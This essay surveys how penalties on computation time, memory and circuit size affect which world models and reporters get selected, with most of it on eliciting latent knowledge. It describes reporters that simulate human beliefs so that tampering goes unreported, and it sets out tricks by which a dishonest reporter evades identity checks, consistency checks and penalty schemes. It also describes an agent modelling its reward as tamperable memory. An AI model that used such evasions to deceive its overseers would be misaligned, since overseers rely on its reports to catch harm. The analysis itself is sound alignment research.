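
A model selected for speed can also leave things out. Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) explains why a model selected for description length usually doesn't. Suppose someone sends a photon into empty space, and the expansion of the universe carries it too far away for anyone to detect again. A model in which the photon then vanishes needs an extra law, which makes the program longer. Letting the photon continue, or including extra galaxies, requires more memory and more steps but no more code.

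Yudkowsky also gives a case where this matters for values. A spaceship sets out to found a colony so far away that no message could ever come back. The colonists' future happiness may be a good reason to send the ship, but that reason disappears if the model drops everything that has passed out of reach, even though the utility function is unchanged.

How much a model leaves out depends on the penalty. Suppose there are a hundred billion galaxies and each takes equally long to compute. Under Kt, a model that computes only ours saves log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. But the extra rules it needs to make the night sky look right would almost certainly take more than 37 bits, so the model with all the galaxies scores better. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly wrote that a logarithmic penalty on memory wouldn't change most judgements, but might determine the choice between many worlds and collapse.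 The number of quantum branches can grow exponentially, so even its logarithm can be large.

A linear penalty on computation time leaves out much more than Kt does. Suppose a factory has a thousand identical machines with two counters each, and the utility function adds up the smaller counter from every machine. The agent can observe only ten of the machines. A model that leaves out the other 990 needs, say, 20 more bits to specify the exception. It runs a hundred times as fast, but that saves only about 7 bits under Kt, so Kt favors the model with all the machines. If each machine takes 2³⁰ steps to simulate, a linear penalty of λ bits per step favors leaving out the hidden machines whenever λ is above about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. KT, which adds one bit per step, would certainly leave them out.

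No bridge can then recover the lost information, because the model's state contains nothing about the hidden machines. A bridge could only output a constant or a guess for them, so the agent could wreck all 990 without changing its utility.

A model could also fill in detail only when someone looks. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) describes how this could let a simulation of human experience run with less computation. The simulation could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant objects in a highly compressed form, and generate what people see in an electron microscope as they look.

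A model like this gives an agent with a utility function odd incentives. In the factory, opening a door would bring a machine into existence and add its smaller counter to the total, so the agent would gain utility just by opening doors. If the utility function counted injured workers as a loss, the agent would do better to keep the doors shut.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, deliberately use such a penalty to stop an agent from caring about the world outside its room. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. It cares only about reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so influencing the outside world can't increase its reward. But the agent has to learn this. It might instead adopt a model in which its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's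 memory, which could change after the operator leaves. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past equally well, so the agent's choice between them depends on the prior.

During an episode, each model may use only ℓ cells of working memory, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1. This penalty is linear in memory instead of time. With β = ½, each extra cell adds one bit to the penalty. Between episodes, the model can use unlimited memory without penalty. This is meant to lead an accurate model to save memory by updating the outside world only between episodes, so that the outside is in effect frozen while the agent acts.

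Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles on models without this incentive approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model with the incentive needs more memory than the true model. As evidence, they report that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a leaderboard of simulated tasks. This is only loosely related to the assumption, which is about how much memory the most memory-efficient models need, not how much existing agents use.

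Their design freezes the outside world during an episode, but the model can still include it, so a bridge could be used to look for it between episodes. A bridge can't be used to find the 990 machines that the factory model drops, because that model no longer represents them.

Designers who want the agent to value unobserved things could choose the world model by description length and fit to the evidence, then look for a faster program to approximate it. They would have to compare the approximation with the chosen model's full states, including the hidden machines, because a program that matches only the predicted observations could leave the machines out again. This resembles choosing a map because A is short and then running D. It is harder for a world model, since nobody can prove that an approximation is equivalent to the original, and the original may be too slow to produce even one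 state for comparison.

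## Does a time penalty favour translation over simulating a human?

In the example of the two counters, penalising time under Kt changed the choice from a map that used the machine's state to one that read a record of that state, which was probably worse. *Eliciting latent knowledge* raises the hope that a time penalty could instead improve the choice, because a reporter that describes what is really happening might need less computation than one that describes what people would believe.

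The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's locks and other devices. For each possible plan, a predictor takes recent camera footage and produces the video the camera would record if the system carried out the plan. A second model, trained on human judgements, rates how good the video looks, and the system chooses the plan with the best rating. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy, or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video looks as good as if the diamond were safe.

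Extra cameras help, but a clever enough plan could fool those too. But the predictor's internal state should reflect what really happened. To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the thief has left, the predictor has to account for the picture in front of the lens. People could then train a reporter to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter would be a bridge from the predictor's world model to the everyday human one.

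### Two reporters that agree in training

Christiano, Cotra and Xu treat both world models as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend directly on which, and probabilities for each node given those it depends on. Inference means observing some nodes and working out the probabilities of the rest. The predictor's net might have a node for each point in space, representing what is there. The human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag".

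The direct translator computes the human nodes from the predictor's nodes. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the diamond and looks up which human category that point belongs to. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs inference in the human net, and answers with what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The trainers can only use questions they are sure they can answer. They might collect cases in which a weak AI controlled the vault and any tampering was obvious. A person watching videos of these cases reaches the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers. The reporters differ once a stronger AI fools the camera in a way nobody would notice. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. With the human simulator, the system would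 still have an incentive to choose plans that fool people.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) treats the human simulator as one example of a more general failure, in which a reporter works out answers itself instead of reading them from the predictor. Such a reporter learns from human-level questions, so its abilities won't extend to harder ones. A time penalty looks like a natural remedy, since the reporter may be repeating work the predictor has already done.

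### Penalising length

Christiano, Cotra and Xu first consider a penalty on length. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model and a method of inference. The translator needs definitions of human concepts, but not everything people know about how those concepts are related. Training a reporter for only one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds, should favour the translator further. The translator would then need only a few definitions, while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

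Their counterexample is a very large predictor. The human model stays the same size, but the translator may have to grow. If the predictor describes the world in terms of fields, the translator has to get from fields to atoms, then to molecules, then to solid objects before it can count the people in a room. Suppose the human simulator is 10⁹ bits long and the translator needs one bit for every 5,000 nodes in the predictor. The translator is shorter if the predictor has fewer than five trillion nodes. At 10¹³ nodes, a size they mention, the translator is 2 × 10⁹ bits long, twice the length of the simulator.

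The translator doesn't have to grow like this. If the same rule recognises a diamond everywhere, extra points in space add almost nothing to the translator's length. They acknowledge that the physics example also can't be extended forever. They are more worried about learned models whose internal workings don't correspond to any abstraction people would recognise.

They also work through a more precise case based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of a few kinds of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator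 is shorter once the objects are large enough. It can also be faster, because the translator has to check every cell in a pattern. The length estimate is less convincing for regular patterns, which have short descriptions. The speed estimate is less convincing because a check that stops at the first wrong cell would usually finish early.

There is an argument that the translator's description length must be fairly small after all. A long enough list of true answers to questions that are too hard for people would rule out every reporter except the translator. A short program could search through all reporters for one that matches the list, so the translator's description length is at most the length of the list plus that of the search program. But nobody has the list, and if the search had to try every program up to 2 × 10⁹ bits, it would take at least 2 to the power of two billion steps.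 Kt would then add the two billion bits back.

### Penalising time

The human simulator has to run inference in the human model to answer even one question, while the translator only has to look up the answer. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the answer to almost any question could depend on a great many of them. If human inference took a fixed amount of time, translation would be slower than simulation for any large enough predictor.

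Christiano, Cotra and Xu see some hope that a time penalty could favour translation, because human inference need not take a fixed amount of time. Exact inference in a realistic model is infeasible, so a human simulator can only approximate it, and more computation would improve its answers. The predictor has already done a lot of inference in its own net, and the translator can reuse the results.

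Suppose that the translator reads 1% of the 10¹³ nodes, at one step per node. Suppose also that human inference takes 2³⁰ steps on an easy question, such as one about clear footage, and 2⁵⁰ on a hard one that combines many faint clues. (Only the number of nodes comes from the 2021 report.)

| Reporter | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10¹¹ | 100 seconds |
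| Human simulator, easy question | 2³⁰ | 1 second |
| Human simulator, hard question | 2⁵⁰ | 13 days |

The simulator is about 93 times as fast on the easy question, and the translator is about 11,000 times as fast on the hard one. The mix of questions in training therefore determines which one a penalty on time alone favours. If the penalty uses the average number of steps, it favours the translator when more than about one question in 11,000 is hard. If it uses the average logarithm of the number of steps, it favours the translator only when more than about a third of the questions are hard.

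A logarithmic penalty also does little to favour the translator. On a hard question, the translator takes about 10¹¹ steps and the simulator about 10¹⁵, which gives the translator an advantage of only about 13 bits under Kt, yet it is a billion bits longer. By comparison, specifying one arbitrary node among 10¹³ takes 43 bits. If the score also includes the predictor's own running time, at one step per node, the advantage falls below 7 bits. A linear penalty can favour the translator, because saving about 10¹⁵ steps on a hard question makes up for a billion extra bits if the penalty is more than about one bit per million steps.

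In online discussion of the 2021 report, a reader asked why reusing the predictor's work wouldn't save length as well as time. A co-author replied that it would, but that the saving in length can't exceed the length of the human model. The saving in time can be as large as all the computation used for inference in the human model, and that computation grows as computers improve.

In the example, the saving in length is at most 10⁹ bits however large the predictor becomes. With a thousand times as much computing power, the predictor might have 10¹⁶ nodes, translation might take 10¹⁴ steps, and the hardest human inference might take about 10¹⁸. The translator would then save a thousand times as many steps, but the ratio between the two running times would be the same, so its advantage under Kt would still be 13 bits. More computing power helps the translator only if the penalty counts the steps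 themselves. Even then, if the translator also became a thousand times as long, its advantage under a linear penalty would grow little faster than its length.

Another reader pointed out that the human model might grow too. People with AI assistants could learn more science as computing power increased, and a reporter that imitated them would have to contain what they had learned. The same author agreed, but suspected that there is a limit to what people can learn by doing science and none to how hard inference problems can get. The assistants might also share most of their parameters with the predictor and so add little length. These seem like good reasons to expect more from a time penalty than from a length penalty, though the author didn't hold the view strongly.

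A time penalty may not favour translation if the inference problems in training are too easy. The real world contains extremely hard problems, but a human simulator only has to solve those that the trainers ask about. Asking about the hardest problems may not help either, because some, such as decrypting a message, could be too hard for both the translator and the human simulator. The useful questions are those that are hard to answer by human inference, that the predictor has already solved, and whose answers the trainers know. Christiano, Cotra and Xu couldn't rule out a training set that would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they found this approach more hopeful than any of the earlier ones.

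### Other rivals

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger is more sceptical. He argues that the translator must save enough computation, or make few enough errors, to outscore every other possible reporter despite its extra length, so being faster than the human simulator isn't enough. The score also has to penalise length, or it would select a lookup table. With that penalty, a large enough predictor can make the translator so long that its speed no longer compensates.

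A third reporter, the patched simulator, shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 of a million training questions are hard. The patched simulator is a human simulator with a table of the answers to those hard questions. Each entry has an 80-bit fingerprint, computed from the question and the video, and a one-bit answer, so the table takes 81,000 bits. Because it looks up these answers, the patched simulator never has to run for 13 days on a training question.

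| Reporter | Length in bits | Average steps | Length + log₂ steps | Length + 0.01 × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 10⁹ + 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Patched simulator | 10⁹ + 81,000 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 10⁹ + 81,030 | 1.01 × 10⁹ |
| Direct translator | 2 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁹ + 37 | 3 × 10⁹ |

Kt ranks the ordinary human simulator first. The linear penalty ranks the translator above the human simulator, as the penalty's supporters hope, but it ranks the patched simulator above both. On any new question, the patched simulator still gives the answer a person would believe.

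With more hard questions in the same proportion, the table would grow too long, and the translator would overtake the patched simulator after about 25 million of them. But labelling that many would take almost 900,000 years of computing if each required 13 days of human inference. The 2021 report's author had suggested in the same online discussion that a small number of good examples would be enough to rule out bad reporters, so the trainers could use a lot of computation on each. But a small set is also easy to memorise. Labelling would take much less computation if the trainers staged the scenes themselves and so already knew where the diamond was.

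Hubinger reports finding many extra terms that help the translator more than the human simulator. None worked without also penalising length, so he doesn't regard any as a full solution when the translator can be arbitrarily longer than the simulator. This objection rules out a guarantee that covers every possible predictor, but it is a weaker argument against using a time penalty in practice, because nobody knows how long translators for real models have to be.

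Christiano, Cotra and Xu would also accept a best-scoring reporter that combined direct translation with shortcuts, because people might then be able to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. They suggest that a person, helped by AI, could learn to do well at the same penalised task using knowledge in a form that people can read, and could then use the translation honestly. They thought it plausible that better penalties would produce such a reporter, but put the chance below one half. The patched simulator wouldn't help with this plan, because it contains no translation.

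### Making simulation cost more

The trainers could also try to make it harder for a reporter to simulate a human without being detected. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose some plans repeatedly access a certain memory location, and doing so can corrupt the camera. Under these plans, the predictor gives a 49% chance that tampering will make the diamond look safe and a 1% chance that the vault will really protect it, so the diamond looks safe about half the time.

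People don't know what the memory access does, so before seeing the video they give tampering and real protection a 1% chance each. When they see a safe-looking diamond, they consider the two equally likely. A human simulator would therefore report tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time. It would report both together only 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if the two were independent. The translator would report tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both 0.5% of the time, which is what independence predicts. The trainers could penalise reporters for the suspicious negative correlation.

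A dishonest reporter could get around this check by adjusting its answers. To know how to adjust them, it would have to find where the human model makes mistakes, perhaps by running the predictor on many inputs. The time penalty would count all of that computation, so honest translation might become the fastest way to pass the check.

But a smaller model might be enough to find the mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider an intermediate model twice the size of the human net and a predictor 10¹² times its size. If work is proportional to the number of nodes, a reporter could run the intermediate model a million times and still do 1/5,000 of the work of a translator that reads 1% of the predictor. They say that this counterargument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check could still give translation a large computational advantage. The example shows only that the computation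 needed to cheat doesn't have to grow with the size of the predictor.

Some entries to a later prize competition instead tested whether a reporter would be useful for predicting what humans think. The Alignment Research Center, which also produced the 2021 report, gives a general reply to these proposals in *ELK prize results*. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, then so is a scrambled version of the human simulator. The scrambled version would pass the test because it would be useless to someone trying to predict humans, since unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict humans from scratch. The reply assumes that simulation is still shorter and faster than translation after adding the length and running time that scrambling requires.

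### Can translation cost without limit?

If there is no upper limit on the resources a translator might need, it isn't clear that any training method could find the translator. A method that searches only up to a fixed level of complexity would miss every translator above it. Any prior over infinitely many reporters gives a long enough translator almost no weight, and the training answers can't improve its odds against the human simulator. Critics of the 2021 report concluded that its worst case couldn't be solved without a limit on the resources the translator needs.

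One of the report's authors replied that the translator can be arbitrarily large, but probably not relative to the predictor. It might always be about a thousandth of the predictor's size, for example. The reply depends on a restricted meaning of knowledge, in which the predictor knows a fact only if its behaviour depends on that fact in a way that improves its predictions. The translator then shouldn't need much more than the part of the predictor that uses the fact, plus something that depends only on the human model. If so, learning the predictor and translator together needn't be much harder than learning the predictor alone.

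This helps find a translator, but it doesn't mean a time penalty would favour one. In the example, the number of steps translation takes is always 1% of the number of nodes in the predictor. If the hardest human inference stays at 2⁵⁰ steps, translation becomes slower than that inference once the predictor has more than about 10¹⁷ nodes.

Another difficulty is that the limit may apply only to facts that the predictor represents explicitly. The predictor might represent the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries, but not whether the diamond is inside the vault, so the reporter has to calculate that itself. This calculation is easy, but other questions need much more work. If the predictor represents how someone has set up a row of dominoes, for example, it is unclear whether the reporter should also have to work out how they will fall. The restricted meaning of knowledge can also leave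 out the most important facts. Once the predictor has established that a screen will block the camera, whatever happens behind the screen may make no difference to the video. The predictor might then not count as knowing whether the diamond is still there, which is what people want to ask.

One proposed definition of knowledge scores programs as Levin complexity does. A fact is known at level L if some program with a score below L can read a record of the predictor's computation and give the right answer. The program may give no answer in some situations, but any answer it gives must be right. Without that condition, a tiny program that always answered "yes" would make a fact count as known whenever the right answer was yes.

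This definition would rule out answers that the predictor's state implies in principle but that take far too long to extract. It has a loophole, because a program could recognise one situation and store the answer to it, so every fact is known at some level. That is acceptable for safety as long as the level is low enough for the reporter to be usable, since reporting too much does no harm. The more serious worry is that the predictor could use a fact that is known only at a high level. The definition's proposer conjectured, but didn't prove, that anything an AI system can use in its plans would be known at a fairly low level.

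An upper limit on the computation a reporter needs is easier to find for a fixed set of questions. People can break each question down into simpler ones until they can read the answers directly from the predictor's state, then add up the computation for all the steps. The total is usually an overestimate, but it is finite. This method gives no limit for a reporter that can answer every question, since there is always a harder one. For the SmartVault, though, a few questions about the diamond and the camera might be enough.

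Another argument is that a rule which ignores the predictor can't reliably select the translator. A translator that reads a diamond's position from certain nodes won't work with a predictor that uses those nodes for something else, and a fixed penalty on length or time doesn't measure whether the reporter is reading the right nodes. One reader objected that a translator attached to the wrong predictor would produce nonsense rather than imitate a human, and so would fail the training questions. That seems right, but the problem remains because the right translator's length and running time depend on the predictor. The same penalty could therefore select the translator for one predictor and the human simulator for another.

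In practice, translators might be short because learned models use many of the same concepts as people. This is most plausible for language models, which learn from human writing. But the resemblance might not last, because a predictor with unlimited computing power could do better by tracking every molecule of air than by using human concepts. If the overlap with human concepts first increases and then decreases as models improve, evidence from today's models may not apply to much stronger ones.

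### Recent work

Current research still uses the two reporters, but the 2026 papers approach the problem in other ways. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct feedback isn't enough by itself. It defines honesty as giving the answer that the system itself considers most probable. It also replaces the human simulator with the more general evaluation simulator, which predicts the judgement of whatever person or system checks the answers. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions would differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

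Their main theorem concerns an evaluator that is always right in training but would be wrong in some other circumstances. If the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. A time penalty can distinguish between them, because systems that give the same answers may take different amounts of time to compute them. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using a time penalty, but it gives no reason to think that the penalty would favour the honest system.

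Friedl and colleagues also leave out both computational demands that matter here. They assume that the developers and the system use the same variables, so there is no gap between world models to bridge. They also assume that every system makes the best possible use of its world model, which sets aside differences in computing power, so a human simulator would never run short of time.

Under a second, more discouraging theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system is an evaluation simulator. An honest system loses points each time it disagrees with a wrong label. With a time penalty, it could still score higher overall if it saved enough computation to make up for the lost points. In the table of three reporters, every question has a correct label, so mistakes would reduce the translator's lead over the human simulator. Christiano,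 Cotra and Xu thought that trainers might need an error rate as low as one in a billion. They thought this might be achievable if people took enough care, then looked for the few examples with the most influence on the reporter and relabelled or removed them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same distinction between a direct translator and a human simulator. The method trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each evaluator is. After training, people ask the model for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly from the training evaluators to one that is better than any of them.

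The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a strategy that doesn't require choosing between reporters. The strategy starts with cases where nobody has tampered with the sensors and looks for the normal reason the predicted video shows a diamond. For each new plan, it tests whether the same reason still explains the video. If a thief has put a picture in front of the camera, the video shows a diamond for a different reason, and the test should flag the plan. The strategy doesn't need translation to be shorter or faster than human inference, but it needs a way to find the normal reason inside the predictor and to recognise when that reason no longer applies.

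## Penalties on which parts of the model a bridge uses

A plain time penalty depends on how many steps a reporter takes, regardless of what it reads. The direct translator reads the predictor's intermediate results about what is happening in the vault, while the human simulator needs only the video. Several proposals would base a penalty on this difference. Most come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* or from the prize competition that the Alignment Research Center held after it in early 2022.

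### Counting the work upstream

A predictor computes its variables in some order, and the predicted video comes last. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests letting the reporter choose which variables to read, then penalizing it for its own steps and for all the computation that produced those variables. Reading early variables then adds little to the penalty, while reading the finished video adds as much as running the whole predictor.

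Suppose the predictor simulates an hour in the vault at 10¹² steps a minute. A thief takes the diamond in minute 10 behind a fake screen, and the screen rips in minute 50. The translator can report the theft after 10¹³ steps. The human simulator has to run the full hour, or 6 × 10¹³ steps, because a clue anywhere in the video could change what a person would conclude. A factor of six adds only 2.6 bits under Kt, so this penalty also works better if it counts steps directly.

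The same idea could help with records in general, because a model usually has to compute what happened before it can compute the record of it. In the example of the two counters, B's score would include the time the new model takes to produce the record. If that time were long enough, A would have the better Kt score, provided the product A reads took no longer to produce.

The counterexample is a reporter that reads the variables in order and stops at the first good argument for an answer. The translator stops when it can tell whether the diamond is really there. A rival stops then too, or earlier if it can tell that people will believe the diamond is there. People's beliefs are correct in training, so the rival gives the right answers. It never reads further than the translator, but it uses some extra computation to look for the second kind of argument. If stopping early saves more computation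 in training than that search uses, the rival incurs the smaller penalty.

A careful robber might first tamper with the camera so that it always shows the diamond, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is compromised, people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it is not yet settled whether the robber will steal it. The rival reports that the diamond is safe without using any later part of the model. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked entrants to handle cases where a model can predict the human's belief before it can determine the truth.

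Some entrants proposed limiting how many variables the reporter reads, but a few variables may be enough to predict what people will believe without being enough to determine what is true. Others proposed that the reporter read only a small, fixed set of variables for each question. This fails if the predictor stores facts as a list of sentences, because a fact's place in the list might depend on the order in which the predictor added them.

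Another idea was to show each reporter a random subset of the variables, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. Suppose the translator needs 10¹¹ variables and the simulator needs a million pixels of video. To give the translator even a one-in-three chance of getting them all, the trainers can drop only about one variable in 10¹¹. The simulator would lose a pixel in only about one subset in 100,000, so nearly every subset that allows translation also allows simulation.

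### Reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would give nonsense with a predictor whose nodes have different meanings. The human simulator keeps working with a different predictor as long as that predictor stores the video in the same way.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore suggest a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. If a predictor is n bits long and a reporter needs k of those bits to have particular values, it works with 2^(n−k) predictors. The penalty is then n − k bits, which falls by one for each bit of the predictor that the reporter depends on.

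The reasoning is that a translator's parameters can also help describe the predictor, since they specify how human concepts appear inside it. A long translator might then add little to the total description length, because it shortens the rest of the description by nearly as much.

Nobody can count all the predictors, so the practical version searches for the simplest alternative predictor that works with the reporter. The penalty is the difference in complexity between the real predictor and this alternative. The trainers have to define "works" carefully, or the search will find a predictor that always predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will happen.

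A human simulator can evade the penalty by checking the predictor's identity. It stores a description of the real predictor, compares it with the predictor it is reading, and answers with nonsense if they differ, so it works with exactly one predictor. The check takes little time because comparing one random part per question is enough to spoil some answers if the predictor is wrong.

The stored description adds length, but a huge predictor can have a short description if the same physical laws apply to every atom. Christiano, Cotra and Xu don't consider this completely settled, because the predictor also needs a description of the starting conditions, including all its information about human psychology.

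An even simpler trick defeats the practical version. The simulator stores only the predictor's size, which takes about 40 bits for a predictor of 10¹² bits, and outputs nonsense if the predictor is any smaller. The search then finds no simpler alternative and the penalty drops to zero, even though the simulator still works with an enormous number of predictors.

### Consistency across inputs

The negative correlation between tampering and a safe diamond is one sign that a reporter is simulating a human. Trainers could look for many other signs by comparing answers across inputs. Suppose two plans involve nearly the same actions and produce nearly the same video, but tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only for that plan is probably reporting what people would notice.

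Christiano, Cotra and Xu draw an analogy with a result in complexity theory. An examiner with little computing power can confirm far more claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who can't communicate than by questioning one. Each witness would have to keep a false story consistent with the other's answers without knowing what the other had been asked, and in general they can't do this even with exponential time. If the same were true of a reporter's answers on different inputs, honesty might take less computation than any other way to pass.

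In the theorem, though, the examiner's questions are designed so that no false story can pass them all, and nobody has such questions for the vault. A reporter could simulate a human wherever people know the answer and take its other answers from whichever consistent invented world is simplest or fastest to compute. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that some cheating strategy always exists. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories.

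Inventing a world still takes computation, so consistency checks should help the translator somewhat. But the translator might fail some checks because the human model contains errors, and a reporter that shapes its answers to pass the checks can look more consistent than an honest one.

Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding knowledge in language models, relied on a much simpler check. It looks for a feature of a model's activations (the numbers its units produce) that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can pass this check. A feature can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, and label "yes" true and "no" false when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. These labels are perfectly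 consistent but have nothing to do with truth. In the paper's experiments, such methods found whichever feature was most prominent. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a 2026 study of newer prompting and probing methods, found that prominent features other than truth still misled all the methods it tested.

Checks can also cover hypothetical changes. Some competition entries propose making the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer to a question, rerunning the later computation, and checking whether the new answers are consistent with each other. A human simulator can cheat by monitoring one fixed part of the state. If that part has been altered, the simulator treats the alteration as a coded description of the hypothetical and gives the answers a person would give if told to imagine it. Altering the code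 takes a smaller change than altering the representation of the diamond, so the test selects the change to the code.

### The circuit distillation prior

A 2022 proposal, the circuit distillation prior, keeps the idea that a translator also describes the predictor but replaces the count of predictors with a probability. Let c be circuit size, and give every circuit a prior probability of 2^(−c), which treats each gate as one bit. M is the predictor and f is a reporter that reads M, the camera footage and a question. The direct translator is f+, and f− is a human simulator with an invented consistent world. A reporter that gets a training question wrong or fails a consistency check has no weight. Any other reporter has the weight

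p*(f) = 2^(−c(f)) × P(M′ = M | f works with M′).

Here M′ is a circuit drawn at random from the prior, and f works with M′ if it still gives the right training answers when it reads M′ instead of M. The second factor is the probability that M′ is then M itself. It equals 1 if f works only with M, and it is tiny if f works with almost anything. Since f does work with M,

P(M′ = M | f works with M′) = 2^(−c(M)) / P(f works with M′).

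The denominator adds up the prior probabilities of all the circuits that f works with. The proposal approximates this sum by 2^(−m(f)), where m(f) is the size of the smallest such circuit. Taking the negative logarithm of the weight gives a score, where lower is better:

c*(f) ≈ c(f) + c(M) − m(f).

The last two terms are the cost of recovering the predictor, given the reporter's answers.

The translator does almost none of the work of answering, so it has to find the answers in M′ in the same form as in M. The proposal therefore sets m(f+) = c(M), which makes the recovery cost zero. The human simulator already has the footage and needs only a model of a human, H, from the predictor. So m(f−) = c(H), and the recovery cost is the size of the predictor without its human model, c(M−H). Without the recovery cost, the translator wins if c(f+) < c(f−). With it, the condition is

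c(f+) < c(f−) + c(M−H).

Suppose the human model has 10⁹ gates, the rest of the predictor 10¹², the simulator 10¹⁰ and the translator 5 × 10¹¹. On circuit size alone, the simulator wins because it is fifty times smaller than the translator. Adding the recovery cost raises the simulator's score to 1.01 × 10¹², so the translator wins with 5 × 10¹¹.

M′ doesn't have to predict the video. If it did, the smallest circuit that worked would be M for every reporter, since the proposal assumes that M is already the simplest good predictor. Every reporter's recovery cost would then be zero.

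The recovery cost and the upstream penalty can have opposite effects. The upstream penalty disfavours a reporter that reads variables requiring a lot of computation to produce, while the distillation prior favours it, because any M′ that works would have to do that computation too. In the example of the two counters, a record that took many gates to produce would count against B under the upstream penalty and in its favour under the distillation prior.

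### Why identity checks gain nothing, and what remains open

Suppose the human simulator compares a billion of the predictor's gates with a stored copy to lower its recovery cost. Each comparison adds one gate to the simulator, but it also lowers the recovery cost by one because the smallest predictor that passes needs one more gate. These effects cancel, but the simulator also needs gates to combine the comparisons and produce nonsense when they fail, so its score gets slightly worse. Random spot checks don't help either, because a circuit that can look up any gate has to be connected to all of them.

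Checking only the predictor's size no longer works. About 2^c(M) circuits have the same size as M and all are equally probable, so picking out M still takes c(M) bits. The approximate formula leaves this out because it depends only on the smallest circuit that works, not on how many there are. The earlier penalty had the same flaw. Adding random gates to small predictors before the reporter reads them should make the approximation safe to use.

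A check might still succeed if it could identify the predictor with fewer gates than c(M−H), perhaps by testing the results of a few computations. It would also need a longer description than M−H, because with a shorter one, "the first circuit that passes this check" would describe a simpler predictor than the one training found. This combination is demanding, but nobody has ruled it out for large predictors with short descriptions. Even with such a check, the condition for translation would be c(f+) < c(f−) + c(check), which is still looser than the original one.

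The translator also loses to the simulator if it is too large, as it would be in the example with 2 × 10¹² gates. The proposal's defenders think a translator is less likely to be much larger than the predictor when size is measured in gates rather than description length, but they give no argument for this.

Another difficulty is that a circuit smaller than M might work with the translator by simulating a human and writing the answers where the translator reads them. This fake predictor would need H, the simulator and a back-translator that converts human answers into the predictor's format. The proposal assumes that back-translation takes about as many gates as translation, so the fake can be smaller than M only if the translator is too. It then argues that a simulator as accurate as the translator would need at least about as many gates as M, in which case the translator would be favored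 on circuit size alone.

That argument fails if the training questions are easy enough for a small simulator, like the one in the example. The result then depends on the back-translator:

| Back-translator | Fake predictor | Translator's score | Simulator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10¹¹ gates | 5.11 × 10¹¹ gates | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 1.01 × 10¹² |
| 10¹¹ gates | 1.11 × 10¹¹ gates | 1.39 × 10¹² | 1.01 × 10¹² |

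The translator wins narrowly in the first case and loses in the second. The second case seems more realistic, because writing one standard diamond in the predictor's format should be much easier than recognising every form a diamond can take.

To avoid penalising a large translator all at once, some entrants in the competition proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and penalising only the change from one reporter to the next. This would suit an agent that often replaces its world model. But a stronger predictor may introduce an entirely new way of representing the world that at first has little influence on its predictions. The Alignment Research Center points out that adding a human simulator for the new part could then incur a smaller penalty than adding a translator for it, and the reporter would end up part translator and part human simulator.

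### Rebuilding the predictor's state from the answers

The reverse approach is to compress the predictor's state given the reporter's answers. A second AI, which has already seen the video, tries to guess the predictor's activations from the answers, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. A translator's report that a thief has put up a screen narrows down the predictor's state. A human simulator's answers can't help the second AI because they depend only on the video.

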